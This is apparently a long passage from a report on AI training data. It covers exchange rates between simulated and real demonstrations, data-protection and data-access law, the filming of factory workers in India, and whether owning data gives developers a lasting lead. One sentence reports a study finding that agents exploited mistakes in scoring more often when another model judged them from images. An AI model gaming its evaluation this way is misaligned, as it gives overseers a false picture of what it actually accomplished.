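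A copy of a website may leave out slow pages, pop-ups or unusual error messages, so an agent that has practised only on copies may not know how to handle these. A copy can also contain mistakes. If an item disappears from the basket when the agent opens the next page, the agent may learn to add it twice. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) recommends checking that every task is possible and that the copy keeps track of changes correctly.

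Scoring is most reliable when a program can inspect the result, such as the saved order. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) found that agents were more likely to exploit mistakes in the scoring when another model judged their work from images.

In the same study, agents trained on artificial apps completed 42.28% of tasks on real apps, compared with 40.94% for agents trained on the real apps and about 36.9% for agents without this training. The percentages are consistent with a test of 149 tasks, which would make the difference between the two trained groups only two tasks. The result therefore suggests that the artificial apps were about as good for training as the real ones, but not better.

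Models can also learn skills in practice software that work in other programs. *SoftwareGym* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on recordings from generated programs and tested it on OSWorld, whose applications weren't part of the training. The share of tasks it completed at least once in three attempts rose from 41.4% to 57.0%.

### How many simulated hours equal one real hour?

A developer can measure the exchange rate by training on several amounts of each kind of data, testing every model on the same real tasks, and finding the amounts that give equal results:

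**exchange rate = simulated hours ÷ real hours that give the same result**

In Wang and colleagues' test, π0.5 succeeded 62.2% of the time after 50 real demonstrations, 60.0% after 50 realistic simulated ones, and 77.8% after 100 simulated ones. By interpolation, about 55 simulated demonstrations would match the 50 real ones, a rate of 1.1 simulated per real. The rate in hours is the same if both kinds of demonstration last equally long.

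To work out how much simulated data is worth one unit of real data in a mixture, a developer should divide the simulated data added by the real data it replaces. In *Getting Out and Getting Back*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026; not the Liu team that worked on screen changes) had a robot sort objects from a moving conveyor belt. A pre-trained model succeeded 90% of the time with 100 real and 1,500 simulated demonstrations, at least as often as with 1,000 real ones. The simulated demonstrations replaced at least 900 real ones, so each real demonstration was worth at most about 1.7 simulated ones. This estimate is rough because it comes from one task and 50 attempts per model.

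Simulation is cheaper when the simulated hours needed to replace one real hour cost less than the real hour. Wang and colleagues estimate that simulation costs $9 per task plus $0.765 per demonstration, or about $0.86 per demonstration when a task has 100. At an exchange rate of 1.1 simulated demonstrations per real one, replacing a real demonstration costs about $0.94, compared with $2.42 for teleoperation. The teleoperation price comes from a supplier's blog post, and the simulation price leaves out the cost of training the video model.

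When only a small number of demonstrations is needed, setting up a simulation can take more time than it saves. The system in *DREAM* (2026) needs 36 minutes of preparation for one task and 95 minutes for another. It becomes faster than teleoperation only after 73 demonstrations for the first task and 168 for the second.

Simulated demonstrations also become worse substitutes for real ones as more are added. Going from 50 to 100 simulated demonstrations raised π0.5's success by 17.8 points, but going from 100 to 200 raised it by only 7.8. If success levels off below what real data achieves, adding more simulated data can't close the gap.

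### When to simulate and when to collect

A good rule is to simulate where the physics or the scoring is well specified, and to collect real records where it isn't.

| Task | What a developer can specify | Best starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Walking on firm ground | Body, motors, contact and score | Simulation |
| Moving solid objects | Most of the physics, if the images are realistic | Simulation with a small real set |
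| Folding clothes | The result, but not yet the contact in many simulators | Real demonstrations |
| Filling in a web form | The correct saved entry | Artificial software |
| Calming an angry customer | Neither the customer's reactions nor a reliable score | Real records |
| Rare traffic events | The scene, but not how people will react | Real logs, with generated scenes for practice |

Before paying for a large simulated dataset, a robot developer can repeat Hu and colleagues' test by replaying successful real movements in the simulator. If a grasp that works on the robot usually fails in simulation, the simulator isn't ready to produce the dataset.

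### Do simulators still need real data?

Developers still need real records to fit simulators to the world. Liu and colleagues compared a rough simulator with one they had fitted carefully by calibrating the cameras, using measured object masses and adjusting the simulated controllers until they responded like the real ones. The careful fitting raised success by an average of 18 percentage points. Wang and colleagues' video model needed training on matched real and simulated videos. Without that training, π0.5's success rate fell from 60.0% to 44.4%.

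However, fitting can require little data. Wang and colleagues used 1,884 pairs of videos, about 25 hours across all camera views. The real videos came from public datasets, and the resulting model worked for a robot that was new to it. *DREAM* needs one scan, one calibration and one instruction, whether it generates 100 demonstrations or 1,000. *Booster Gym* (2025) measured a humanoid's response delay by sending it commands and reading its joint positions, then varied the delay between 0 and 20 milliseconds in training.

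Simulation therefore needs little real data when a few measurements can describe the object or machine. It needs much more when it has to include people, since no quick measurement shows how drivers will react at a junction or what a customer will ask next. Real data from earlier training is also easy to overlook. π0.5 was trained on data from real robots before it was trained on simulated demonstrations, so its results don't show that simulation alone would have been enough.

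## Permission to collect, keep and share the data

The records that simulation replaces least well, those of how people behave, also need the most permission. A developer should make five checks, starting with the people, because a contract with a camera's owner doesn't create a right to film whoever stands in front of it:

1. Who appears in the record, and does the law allow this use of their data?
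2. Who owns or rents the device?
3. What did the people and the owner agree to?
4. Where may the data go?
5. Can the developer remove it later?

### Who appears in the record

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about anyone who can be identified, whether by face, voice, name badge or login. Whoever decides why and how to use a recording must tell those people what it is for and have a legal basis for using it, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the interests of the people recorded.

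Consent is a weak legal basis for recording at work, because employees may not feel free to refuse. The Legal 500's *More Than Meets The Eye* (2026) explains that German employers who introduce smart glasses rely on legitimate interest instead, which requires weighing the employer's interests against the employees'. The employees' interests will often prevail, because the glasses can record almost continuously and are hard to notice. The employer has a better case if the glasses mainly help with the job, for example in repairs or order picking, but that doesn't automatically justify selling the video to a robot developer. The employer also generally has to assess the risks before recording starts, and may need the agreement of the works council, which represents the staff.

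Getting permission from bystanders is even harder. *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) gives the preliminary view of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. According to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *European Data Protection Board (EDPB) Releases Smart Glasses Statement* (2026), consent obtained after the recording isn't valid. Legitimate interest is particularly hard to claim for AI training, which bystanders wouldn't expect. The exemption for household use doesn't cover professional recording.

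Hamburg's regulator took a stricter view of Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. Mondaq's *Smart Glasses, Sighting The Risks* reports that the regulator found neither consent nor legitimate interest realistically covers bystanders when AI training is switched on. This problem is easier to manage in a factory than on a street, because a collector can announce which shifts it will film and keep visitors away from the cameras.

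Anonymous data falls outside the GDPR, but the same dataset can be anonymous for one party and personal for another. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) take this approach, and Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains it. For example, if a log shows that operator 14 stopped a robot at 10:42, the factory can look up operator 14 in its rota, while a distant buyer may have no realistic way to identify the person. The factory would still need a legal basis for preparing the log and handing it over.

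These rules may loosen. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports the campaign group noyb's view that companies that train AI would be presumed to have an overriding legitimate interest. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* describes the change more mildly, as a clarification that keeps safeguards. The amendments were not law on 10 November, when Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) noted that the European Parliament had yet to agree its position. EU leaders hope to finalise the package by the end of 2027.

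The United States has no general federal privacy law, and employers there can usually monitor the devices they provide. This is why Meta could start recording its American staff without letting them opt out. Some states protect employees further. New York requires written notice of electronic monitoring, and California gives employees of larger companies rights over their personal data. Illinois requires a written release before a company collects a scan of someone's hand or face geometry. Software that tracks 21 points on each hand might fall under that law, so a collector in Illinois should get the release before filming.

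### Who owns the device

The European Union's *Data Act* (2023) has applied since 12 September 2025. It covers connected products, such as cars, industrial robots and smartwatches, which collect data about their use or surroundings and can transmit it. The user is the person or company that owns, rents or leases the product. The data holder is usually the manufacturer.

Users can obtain the data free of charge, in a machine-readable format and at the same quality available to the data holder. Where feasible, they can get it continuously and in real time. They can also tell the data holder to send it to a company of their choice. Products that reach the market after 12 September 2026 must make the data accessible by default.

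The right has exceptions that matter to AI developers. Users can't demand data that the product was never designed to store or send out, so if a car overwrites its camera images, the manufacturer may not have to provide them. Nor can users demand information that the manufacturer's own software infers from several sensors. A car's wheel speeds are therefore covered, but its computed map of nearby road users may not be. The Act also excludes content that a user records, such as a home video. Images that a robot takes to guide its gripper seem closer to sensor readings, but the boundary is open to dispute. Most small manufacturers are exempt from these duties.

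The Act bars users, and any company they give the data to, from using it to develop a connected product that competes with the one that produced it. A factory could give its welding robot's logs to a start-up that predicts breakdowns, because the Act allows new services, but the start-up couldn't use them to build a rival welding robot. It is less clear whether the data could be used to train a general robot model. That may depend on whether the model ends up controlling a competing machine.

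Designated gatekeepers, the large platform companies that the EU regulates under its Digital Markets Act, can't receive data through this right. They include Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. They may not pay users to request data for them, and other recipients may not pass it on to them. The Act still permits voluntary data-sharing contracts, so the exclusion closes one route to the data without banning gatekeepers from having it. (A later section considers the effect on competition.)

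The manufacturer needs permission too. It can use non-personal data from the product only under a contract with the user, and can share that data with others only to fulfil the contract. It may not use the data to learn about the user's production methods in a way that could damage the user's business.

The Digital Omnibus would also amend the Data Act by merging several other data laws into it, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The Council's version would also strengthen protection against trade secrets leaking to countries outside the EU. Until the Council and Parliament agree, the 2023 rules on access, competing products and gatekeepers continue to apply.

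### What people agreed to

Permission to use data for one purpose doesn't cover every other purpose. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, accused General Motors of collecting drivers' locations as often as every three seconds, along with records of hard braking and speeding. The company sold data to consumer reporting agencies, whose reports insurers used to set prices. The FTC said the sign-up process had misled drivers about this. Its final order, from January 2026, bans General Motors for five years from giving such data to these agencies and requires it to get drivers' express consent before collecting most connected-car data. Fleet owners who sell logs for AI training could face similar complaints if their sign-up screens are vague.

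Some workers in India have been recorded for training data without knowing its purpose. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a textile factory in Karur where three men handed out head cameras and smart glasses. Shoba Kirubakaran, who was packing aprons, said it was the third time she had been told to wear a camera, and that nobody had explained why. She learned from NPR's reporter that the video would train robots to do her job. A radio version, *Textile factory workers in India are teaching AI how to do* (Hadid, 2026), reports that some workers are paid for the recordings but many others are simply ordered to make them.

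Kirubakaran earns $90 a month, or roughly 38 cents an hour, for working six days a week from about 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. Her colleague Kannagi Periyasaamy, one of the few who knew the purpose of the recordings, received about $2.60 an hour for recording, nearly seven times as much. NPR interviewed only a few workers at one factory, so its report can't show how common either arrangement is. But the difference between the two women suggests that collectors could explain the work and afford to pay for it.

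The Indian Express also warns that the cameras can capture bystanders and private conversations, and that employers could use the same video to measure idle time and working speed. The newspaper suggests that this monitoring may be one reason factories agree to the filming.

The collectors' best argument is that the work pays well by local standards. Sneha Jegadish, who films her own housework for a few hours a day, told NPR she makes around $120 a month, more than Kirubakaran's full-time wage. Ravi Shankar, chief executive of the data company Objectways, says his Indian clients want robots for jobs they can't fill, such as tapping rubber trees or cleaning solar panels in remote areas. He also expects robots to cost more than Indian workers. He argues in *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, that robots should take over some jobs so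 that people "can go and do better things".

These arguments concern the effects of robots and the benefits to willing participants, so they don't justify filming someone who doesn't know why. NPR reports no official response to the practice. AFP quotes the government think tank NITI Aayog as saying that debates about AI neglect India's 490 million informal workers, but that was a general remark from an earlier report.

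Objectways also hires people to film. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the race to train AI robots how to act human* (2025) describes an engineer there who folded towels hundreds of times for an American client. Permission is simpler with employees, but the recordings are less varied. AFP found that the company changes the wallpaper in its imitation apartments after several thousand hours of filming. A buyer may therefore have to pay more for video from real workplaces whose workers have properly agreed.

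### Where the data may go

Under the GDPR, personal data can leave the EU only if the destination has adequate protection or the parties add safeguards, such as standard contract terms. Letting someone abroad view the data can also count as a transfer, which matters because suppliers often send video to other countries for annotation. According to Mondaq, two Swedish newspapers claimed that staff at a Kenyan subcontractor could view intimate footage from Meta's glasses. A developer should list every company that can open the files, including those that only label them.

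Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has barred US companies from selling bulk sensitive personal data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, or to companies and people tied to them. The limits are low for AI datasets. The rule covers precise locations from more than 1,000 US devices, or biometric identifiers from more than 1,000 people, within a year, even if the data is anonymised. A US company could therefore be barred from selling logs from 1,001 American cars to a Chinese developer. American sellers must also make other foreign buyers promise not to resell the data to those countries.

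China restricts exports of vehicle data as well. Under rules in force since October 2021, carmakers should process data inside the car where possible and collect none unless the driver chooses otherwise. Street video that shows faces or number plates counts as "important data", as does personal information about more than 100,000 people. Companies must store important data in China and pass a government security assessment before exporting it. A foreign carmaker may therefore have to train on its Chinese video inside China.

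The Chinese government encourages companies to trade data within the country. It treats data as a factor of production, like land, labour and capital. A policy document from December 2022 separates the rights to hold data, to process and use it, and to sell products made from it, so that several companies can profit from one source. Since 2024, companies have been able to record some data as an asset in their accounts. These measures make it easier to buy data there but don't remove the controls on exporting it.

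Governments revise these lists and thresholds, so a developer should check the current text before each transfer.

### Removing data later

Deleting a video file does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it, because all the training examples affect the same weights. The dependable way to remove that influence is to train the model again without the file. Faster methods adjust the trained model instead, but it is hard to prove that they remove the file's influence completely.

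Saved copies of a model can reduce the retraining needed after recordings are withdrawn. Suppose a developer trains in ten equal stages and saves the model after each one. If the withdrawn recordings were used only in stage nine, the developer can go back to the copy from stage eight and repeat the last two stages, a fifth of the work. If the recordings were used in every stage, the developer has to start again. It therefore makes sense to add data with uncertain or time-limited permission late in training.

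The developer also has to find everything made from a recording. In the *Zero-HLM* project described earlier, 45 demonstrations became 4,800 simulated ones, so withdrawing one original would affect about 107 simulated demonstrations on average. Every clip should carry an identifier that links it to the person, site, device, permitted purposes and expiry date. Every hand track, caption or simulated variation made from the clip should carry the same identifier. The developer should record which identifiers went into each training run.

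Regulators can order the deletion of trained models as well as data. In 2021, the FTC made the photo-app company Everalbum delete facial-recognition models built from users' pictures. The EDPB accepted in its 2024 opinion on AI models that a European regulator could order the deletion of a model trained unlawfully on personal data. Under the Data Act, a company that uses shared data for an unauthorised purpose must erase it on request, and may have to withdraw products or services based on it.

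### A worked case: selling a robot's logs

Suppose a European manufacturer has ten robots at each of 20 customers' factories and wants to sell the robots' camera and controller logs to an American AI developer.

The manufacturer should first watch sample video from every site, because the cameras may show operators, visitors and computer screens. Controller logs can also be personal data, because information that describes someone's actions may "relate" to that person (Van Bael & Bellis, *Anonymisation*, 2026). The manufacturer can remove operator logins, replace clock times with the time since each task began, and crop the video to the robot's work area. If workers can still be identified, the manufacturer and the customer need a legal basis for the sale, a risk assessment and a clear notice to staff.

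The customers own or lease the robots, so they are the users under the Data Act. The manufacturer therefore needs their agreement to sell even purely mechanical data.

The manufacturer's existing contracts probably let it use the logs to diagnose faults, but not sell them. It should offer customers a new agreement that names AI training and the kind of buyer, and it could share the revenue with them. Quietly adding a clause to the standard terms would be risky, because under the Act an unfair term that one business imposes on another is not binding. Some customers will refuse, since cycle times and camera images can reveal their output and methods. If 12 of the 20 accept, the manufacturer can offer data from 120 robots instead of 200.

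Before the data goes to the United States, the manufacturer has to arrange GDPR safeguards for any data that is still personal and ban the buyer from passing the data on. If the buyer is a gatekeeper, the manufacturer needs to sell under a voluntary contract, because customers can't use their access right to supply data to a gatekeeper. Data from customers' factories in China would need a separate check against Chinese export rules.

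Finally, the contract should state what happens if a customer or worker withdraws. The buyer might delete the files within 30 days and leave them out of its next model, but it should promise this only if it can trace them. Even this may not be enough if a regulator finds the original use unlawful.

The manufacturer could avoid most of this work by selling only the controller logs, but those have little value for training a general model, as the section on robots explained. The most useful recordings, which show a worker correcting a failed grasp, are also the most likely to need that worker's permission.

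### How permission fails

The most common problem is a consent form that covers safety monitoring but not AI training. A buyer can spot this by comparing the form's date and stated purpose with those of the sale. If workers signed in 2023 and the company decided to sell the video in 2026, the form almost certainly doesn't mention the sale. Asking workers for consent again is slow, but relying on a broad phrase such as "improving our services" is a poor substitute.

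Software that blurs every face may still leave a screen behind the worker readable. The screen could show a customer's name, a patient's record or an unreleased design. A buyer can run text-recognition software on a sample of the blurred video, then have someone check for badges, reflections and voices.

Missing permission records are harder to see because the videos look normal. The buyer should choose clips at random and ask the seller for the permission record for each one. If 5% of clips have none, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. The buyer should also name a worker and ask for every clip and caption that includes that person, and every training run that used them. A seller who can produce only the original video files won't be able to remove the worker's data if that worker withdraws permission after training.

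## Does holding the data decide who can build frontier systems?

A developer with permission to use a large archive may still have no lasting lead, because rivals may not need the same data or may be able to get something similar. A lead in one application is also different from a lead in general-purpose AI. A million hours of laundry-folding data could make a company the best maker of laundry robots without helping it build a general-purpose model that writes software. People who talk about an "AI race" often treat these two kinds of lead as the same, although the evidence for them is very different.

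### Five questions for a claimed advantage

An investor, buyer or regulator can check a claimed advantage by asking:

1. Does the capability need this data? The best evidence is a comparison of two models that differ only in whether they trained on it.
2. Can rivals buy, collect or simulate a substitute? They don't need the same recordings, only ones that teach a model the same thing, so the useful figures are what a substitute would cost and how many months it would take.
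3. How fast do the returns fall? A tenfold lead in hours means little if the model stopped improving at a tenth of them.
4. Does use of the product bring better data? A deployment loop protects a leader only if the new records cover situations that the model still gets wrong.
5. Is money, computing power or talent the tighter limit? If a developer would rather have twice the processors than twice the recordings, its data probably isn't what keeps rivals out.

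If the capability doesn't need the data, or rivals can replace it within a few months, the other answers hardly matter.

### What economists have found

Varian (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization*, argued that data has diminishing returns like any other input. In one of his examples, a program that recognises dog breeds gained less accuracy from each extra batch of photographs. He also pointed to ImageNet, an image-recognition contest in which errors fell for several years although the number of training images stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from better algorithms, hardware and expertise. But the contest doesn't show that more images would have been useless, and Varian worked for Google, which benefits if regulators believe that its data doesn't shut out competitors.

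Varian's practical observations are harder to dispute. Companies with plenty of data often lacked people who could analyse it, and a company doesn't benefit from data it never uses. A company without data can sometimes get it by giving something away. When Google began working on speech recognition, it had no recordings, so it launched a voice-operated telephone directory and learned from millions of requests.

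A study of Amazon's sales forecasts suggests that the kind of extra data matters as much as the amount. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2018), by Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, measured how forecasts changed as Amazon sold more products and as it sold each product for longer. A longer sales history improved a product's forecast, with diminishing returns, but adding more products to a category mostly didn't help. A company's number of customers or machines may therefore be a poor measure of how useful its data is.

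An entrant with less data can even overtake the leader. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model two firms that compete on price for the same customers, period after period. A firm's product is worth this much to a customer:

**value = *s* + *f*(*N*)**

Here *s* is the product's value before the firm has learned anything from its customers, *N* is the number of periods in which it has sold the product, and *f* rises with *N* until the firm has nothing more to learn.

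Suppose an established cleaning robot is worth $100 a year to a customer and can't improve further. An entrant's robot is worth $80 now but would be worth $110 after a year of sales, and both cost the same to supply. If the established firm cuts its price to cost, the entrant has to charge $20 below cost to win customers, but from the following year it can charge $10 above cost. If the entrant values each year's profit 10% less than the previous year's, those future profits are worth $90 today, so the $20 loss in the first year is worthwhile.

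The entrant wins because its robot will eventually be better, perhaps because of a better algorithm. If both robots could reach only $100, the entrant would never recover its loss and the established firm would keep its customers. Both firms in the model also know exactly how much they will learn, whereas a real entrant has to persuade investors to fund it without that certainty.

Hagiu and Wright argue in *Is knowledge power?* that learning from users protects a leading firm only if customer data adds a lot of value, stays useful, has few substitutes and leads to improvements that rivals can't easily copy. What the firm learns from one customer should also help it serve others. A home robot that learns to catch a slipping plate can use that skill in other homes too, while learning where one family keeps its plates only gives that family a reason not to switch.

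A big company's archive may also lack the data a new product needs. The founder of x.ai, which made a software assistant that arranged meetings by email, said Google's calendars and emails were no threat to him because they contained no examples of an assistant negotiating with a person. His company had to create those examples by putting its assistant into use. By contrast, VAAK, a Tokyo start-up, trained its shoplifting-detection software on 100,000 hours of shop surveillance video, but Hagiu and Wright think many competitors could get similar footage fairly easily.

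### What a tenfold lead is worth

More data can still be worth a lot of money when each addition improves accuracy less than the one before. Hagiu and Wright point out that a collision-warning system needs far more driving data to reach 99.99% accuracy than to reach 90%, but people may not be able to rely on it without those last few percentage points.

A simplified scaling law shows how much depends on the job. Suppose that a robot's failure rate follows this formula, with no floor:

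**failure rate = constant × (amount of data)^(−exponent)**

A follower's robot fails in 3% of attempts. The leader uses the same method with ten times as much data.

| Exponent | Leader's failure rate | Data needed for a 1% failure rate, compared with the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4% | 59,000 times as much |
| 0.3 | 1.5% | 39 times as much |
| 0.5 | 0.95% | 9 times as much |

If customers accept a failure rate of 5%, both companies can sell their robots and the leader gains little from its extra data. If customers accept no more than 2%, only the leader can sell when the exponent is 0.3 or 0.5, and neither company can when it is 0.1. At 1%, the leader can sell only if the exponent is 0.5.

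A low exponent also makes a better method more valuable. With an exponent of 0.1, a method that halves the failure rate has the same effect as using 1,024 times as much data, compared with four times as much for an exponent of 0.5. A leader whose results have almost stopped improving should therefore worry more about a rival's researchers than about the rival's data.

Few companies publish the exponent for failures in use. The scaling laws described earlier mostly concern prediction error, and a real system usually has a floor below which its errors don't fall. Varian gives the rule of thumb that learning by doing cuts unit costs by 10% to 25% each time output doubles, which corresponds to exponents of about 0.15 to 0.42. This rule describes manufacturing costs, so it is only a rough guide to what a robot company might expect.

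### A six-person firm with a huge archive

A small firm can store a very large archive cheaply. According to Sequoia's *Standard Intelligence*, the six-person team at Standard Intelligence, which trained the computer-use model FDM-1, set up 30 petabytes (30 million gigabytes) of storage in San Francisco for less than $500,000. That is roughly a twentieth of what large cloud companies charge. If the storage holds the company's whole archive of 11 million hours, it cost less than five cents per hour of video. Sequoia, an investor in the company, calls the archive the largest in the industry.

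A rival could probably build something similar from screen video that is already online. Labeling that video would take 40,000 hours of input logs, which would cost $800,000 at a hypothetical contractor rate of $20 an hour. The archive doesn't appear to be essential either, since larger developers have built computer-use agents without it.

The company's spending plans also suggest that data isn't its main constraint. SiliconANGLE's *Standard Intelligence raises $75M to develop efficient computer use models* (2026) reports that the company raised $75 million in April 2026 and intends to use the money to buy more computing capacity. The amount raised is at least 150 times what the company paid for storage. The archive helped six people enter the field, but it is unlikely to keep others out.

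### Buying footage

Developers that own no robots or factories can pay for recordings. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that the San Francisco start-up Memories.ai says three of the top five frontier developers are customers, though it won't name them. The company says contributors recorded more than a million hours of first-person video in the first month of its trial service, and it aims for ten million by March 2027. It had raised only $16 million. Even if those developers are customers, they may want the footage for robotics or video research rather than general-purpose models.

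Chinese companies are collecting data on a similar scale. In *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*, an article in the business publication Huxiu, 易 (2026) reports that the retailer JD plans to gather ten million hours within two years from up to 600,000 people, or only about 17 hours each. 易 also reports that Index, a service run by the American robot maker Figure, has received 37.5 million videos and that people in 112 countries have downloaded its app.

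The table compares asking prices, converted at seven yuan to the dollar. The first row comes from Manish Agarwal in The Business Times. His company, Humyn Labs, sells such data. The other rows come from 易.

| Type of data | Price per hour | Cost of a million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Raw first-person video | $2–3 | $2–3 million |
| Data from portable devices, without a robot, in China | 100–300 yuan ($14–43) | $14–43 million |
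| Teleoperated robots in China | 500–1,000 yuan ($71–143) | $71–143 million |

A frontier developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model could afford a million hours of any of these, though no supplier could deliver that much teleoperation quickly. The hours in the table may not all be usable. 易 notes that the hours a worker records, the hours a platform approves and the hours a customer accepts often differ.

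A developer can sign an exclusive contract to try to keep rivals from getting the data it buys. Data is non-rival, meaning one company can use it without leaving less for anyone else. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* uses an economic model to show that firms that own data may still find it profitable to share very little of it.

Exclusivity is expensive, however, because the seller gives up its other customers. If five developers would each pay $3 for an hour of kitchen video, an exclusive buyer has to offer at least $15. That is poor value if a rival can pay someone $3 to film another kitchen. The buyer would also struggle to trace copies if the seller broke its promise. An exclusive contract makes more sense for recordings of events that nobody can stage, such as rare faults in a working factory.

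### SpaceX, Cursor and OpenAI

A company can also buy a product that keeps producing data. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding tool Cursor on 14 August 2026, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Programmers' responses to Cursor's suggestions could help train xAI's coding models.

The price isn't a good measure of what the data is worth, though. AI Central's *Access Revoked* says Cursor's annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to roughly $4 billion in a year, so SpaceX was also buying a fast-growing business and its engineers. The deal also gave Cursor computing power it needed, because its engineers can now use Colossus, SpaceX's large computing cluster.

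Two weeks after the sale, OpenAI announced it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract allowed OpenAI to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to respect its terms of service, and cited Elon Musk's admission in court that xAI had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. This practice, called distillation, lets a follower benefit from the leader's data without seeing it.

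Other developers had cut off competitors in the same way. AI Central reports that in June 2025 Anthropic restricted access to its Claude models for Windsurf, another coding tool, amid reports that OpenAI might buy the company. Two months later, Anthropic ended OpenAI's access too.

The threat to Cursor turned out to be weak. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models handled about 5% of its traffic; Anthropic promised to supply more computing power for Claude in Cursor (Engadget, *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*). OpenAI extended the deadline on the day it expired. SpaceX then renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November and kept offering rivals' models in it (Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

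On 2 December, OpenAI reversed its decision. The new agreement covers its GPT-6 models and includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their output, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Neither company has published the details. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports TechCrunch's guess that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public.

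The dispute matters to anyone buying an AI product for its usage records. If the product runs on other developers' models, the records contain those models' output, and the developers' terms may forbid the buyer from training a competing model on it. A buyer therefore needs to know what share of the records it may legally train on. The records also have substitutes, because users of OpenAI's and Anthropic's own coding tools generate similar ones.

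Computing power may be scarcer than data even here. Clubic also relays a report that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres. If that is right, Anthropic pays this one supplier $15 billion a year, a quarter of Cursor's purchase price.

### The case for fleets and factories

The strongest argument for fleet owners is that only a working robot can record what happens when its own gripper slips in a customer's building, whereas anyone can film a person folding a shirt. As robots improve, such failures become rarer, and finding them takes a larger fleet. If an unfamiliar failure occurs once every 10,000 working hours, a company with 100 robots that each work 2,000 hours a year would see it 20 times a year, while a company with 10,000 such robots would see it 2,000 times.

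Robot makers usually control access to these records through their contracts, although in the EU their customers also have rights over the records. A competitor can't commission the same records because it would first need working robots at customers' sites. Understanding AI explains that once robots can work mostly by themselves, the companies with the best ones could collect the most useful data and pull further ahead. If customers demand very low failure rates, a company could win the whole market with even a modest improvement.

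By this argument, China is better placed than any other country. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots there in 2024, or 54% of the world total. Chinese companies make robots, use them in factories and record people at work nearby, so they can find a fault and test a repair within one supply chain. A spin-off of the robot maker AgiBot has produced 20,000 recording devices and over a million hours of data, according to 易. State-backed centres also collect data, and China's export rules could keep some of the records from foreign developers.

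China's data advantage is smaller than its number of factory robots suggests, because most of them repeat one movement and have no camera. China would gain much more from robots that handle varied work and log their mistakes. If such robots become useful in Chinese factories first, manufacturers there could build a lead that competitors couldn't quickly close with money alone.

### The case for a commodity

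The best evidence on the other side is the falling price of raw first-person video. Agarwal told The Business Times that it sold for $6 to $10 an hour a year earlier, so it has lost more than half its value. He expects companies that sell only raw footage to become "a useless commodity" within nine to twelve months. He has an interest in saying so because he wants to sell more elaborate recordings, but others in the business agree that it is easy to enter. A collector needs little more than a cheap phone and a headband. A manager at a Chinese collection company told 易 that organising people to record gives a firm little protection from competitors.

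Data collection isn't tied to manufacturing countries either. India and South-east Asia have become centres for it because workers there cost less. Household tasks can be filmed anywhere, and factory video tends to be less varied.

Developers can also benefit from data they never obtain. In November 2026, NVIDIA released GR00T 2, a robot model trained on more than 400,000 hours of first-person video along with other data. 易 reports that adding the video raised average progress from 50% to 70% in a test on 72 tasks. At $3 an hour, that much raw video would cost $1.2 million. NVIDIA has released earlier robot models for free, and a company that downloads such a model gets much of the value of the recordings without buying any.

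Raw video is cheap, but some other physical data may stay expensive. Recordings that include touch and precise movements still cost far more, and companies rarely sell records of their robots' failures.

### What would settle the disagreement

The two sides disagree mainly about whether recordings that anyone can commission will be enough to get failure rates as low as customers demand. A developer could test this by training one copy of a pre-trained robot model on $1 million of commissioned recordings and another copy on records from working robots that cost the same to collect and label. It would then count each copy's failures per thousand hours at sites that supplied no data. Repeating the test with records from a fleet ten times as large would show whether a larger fleet gives its owner much advantage.

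Results so far are mixed. Weave's laundry robots support the case for fleets, at least within one job, while Generalist's GEN-1, which was trained mostly on data from people using wearable devices, supports the commodity case. Tesla and Waymo differ in too many ways for their results to settle the question.

Ordinary footage is already much like a commodity. Records of rare failures may not become one, but nobody has shown how much they are worth once a system fails very rarely. How far China's advantage extends will depend on whether models trained in its factories also work better elsewhere. If they don't, its advantage could be large in manufacturing but small in homes, hospitals and shops.

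### Who leads in general-purpose models

Even if fleet owners come to dominate robotics, they may not lead in general-purpose models. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier without owning fleets of cars or factories full of robots. There is no published evidence that adding sensor readings makes a general model better at unrelated work (see the section on sensor networks). Likewise, nearly all the measured gains from vehicle and robot logs are in driving and robotics.

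Records of coding and office work are more clearly connected to frontier systems, because general-purpose models do this work. The developers with the most users can collect more of these records every day and see where their newest models fail. This could become a real advantage. So far, though, computer-use recordings have helped weak agents more than strong ones, and agents can also practise in simulated software.

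Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If private data gave the leaders a decisive advantage, the gap would probably be wider. The estimate is only indirect evidence, because some followers may have used distillation (training on another model's outputs), and some open-weight models come from large companies with their own data. A four-month lead can also be worth a great deal of revenue, though a rival would need much longer than that to build a fleet of a million cars.

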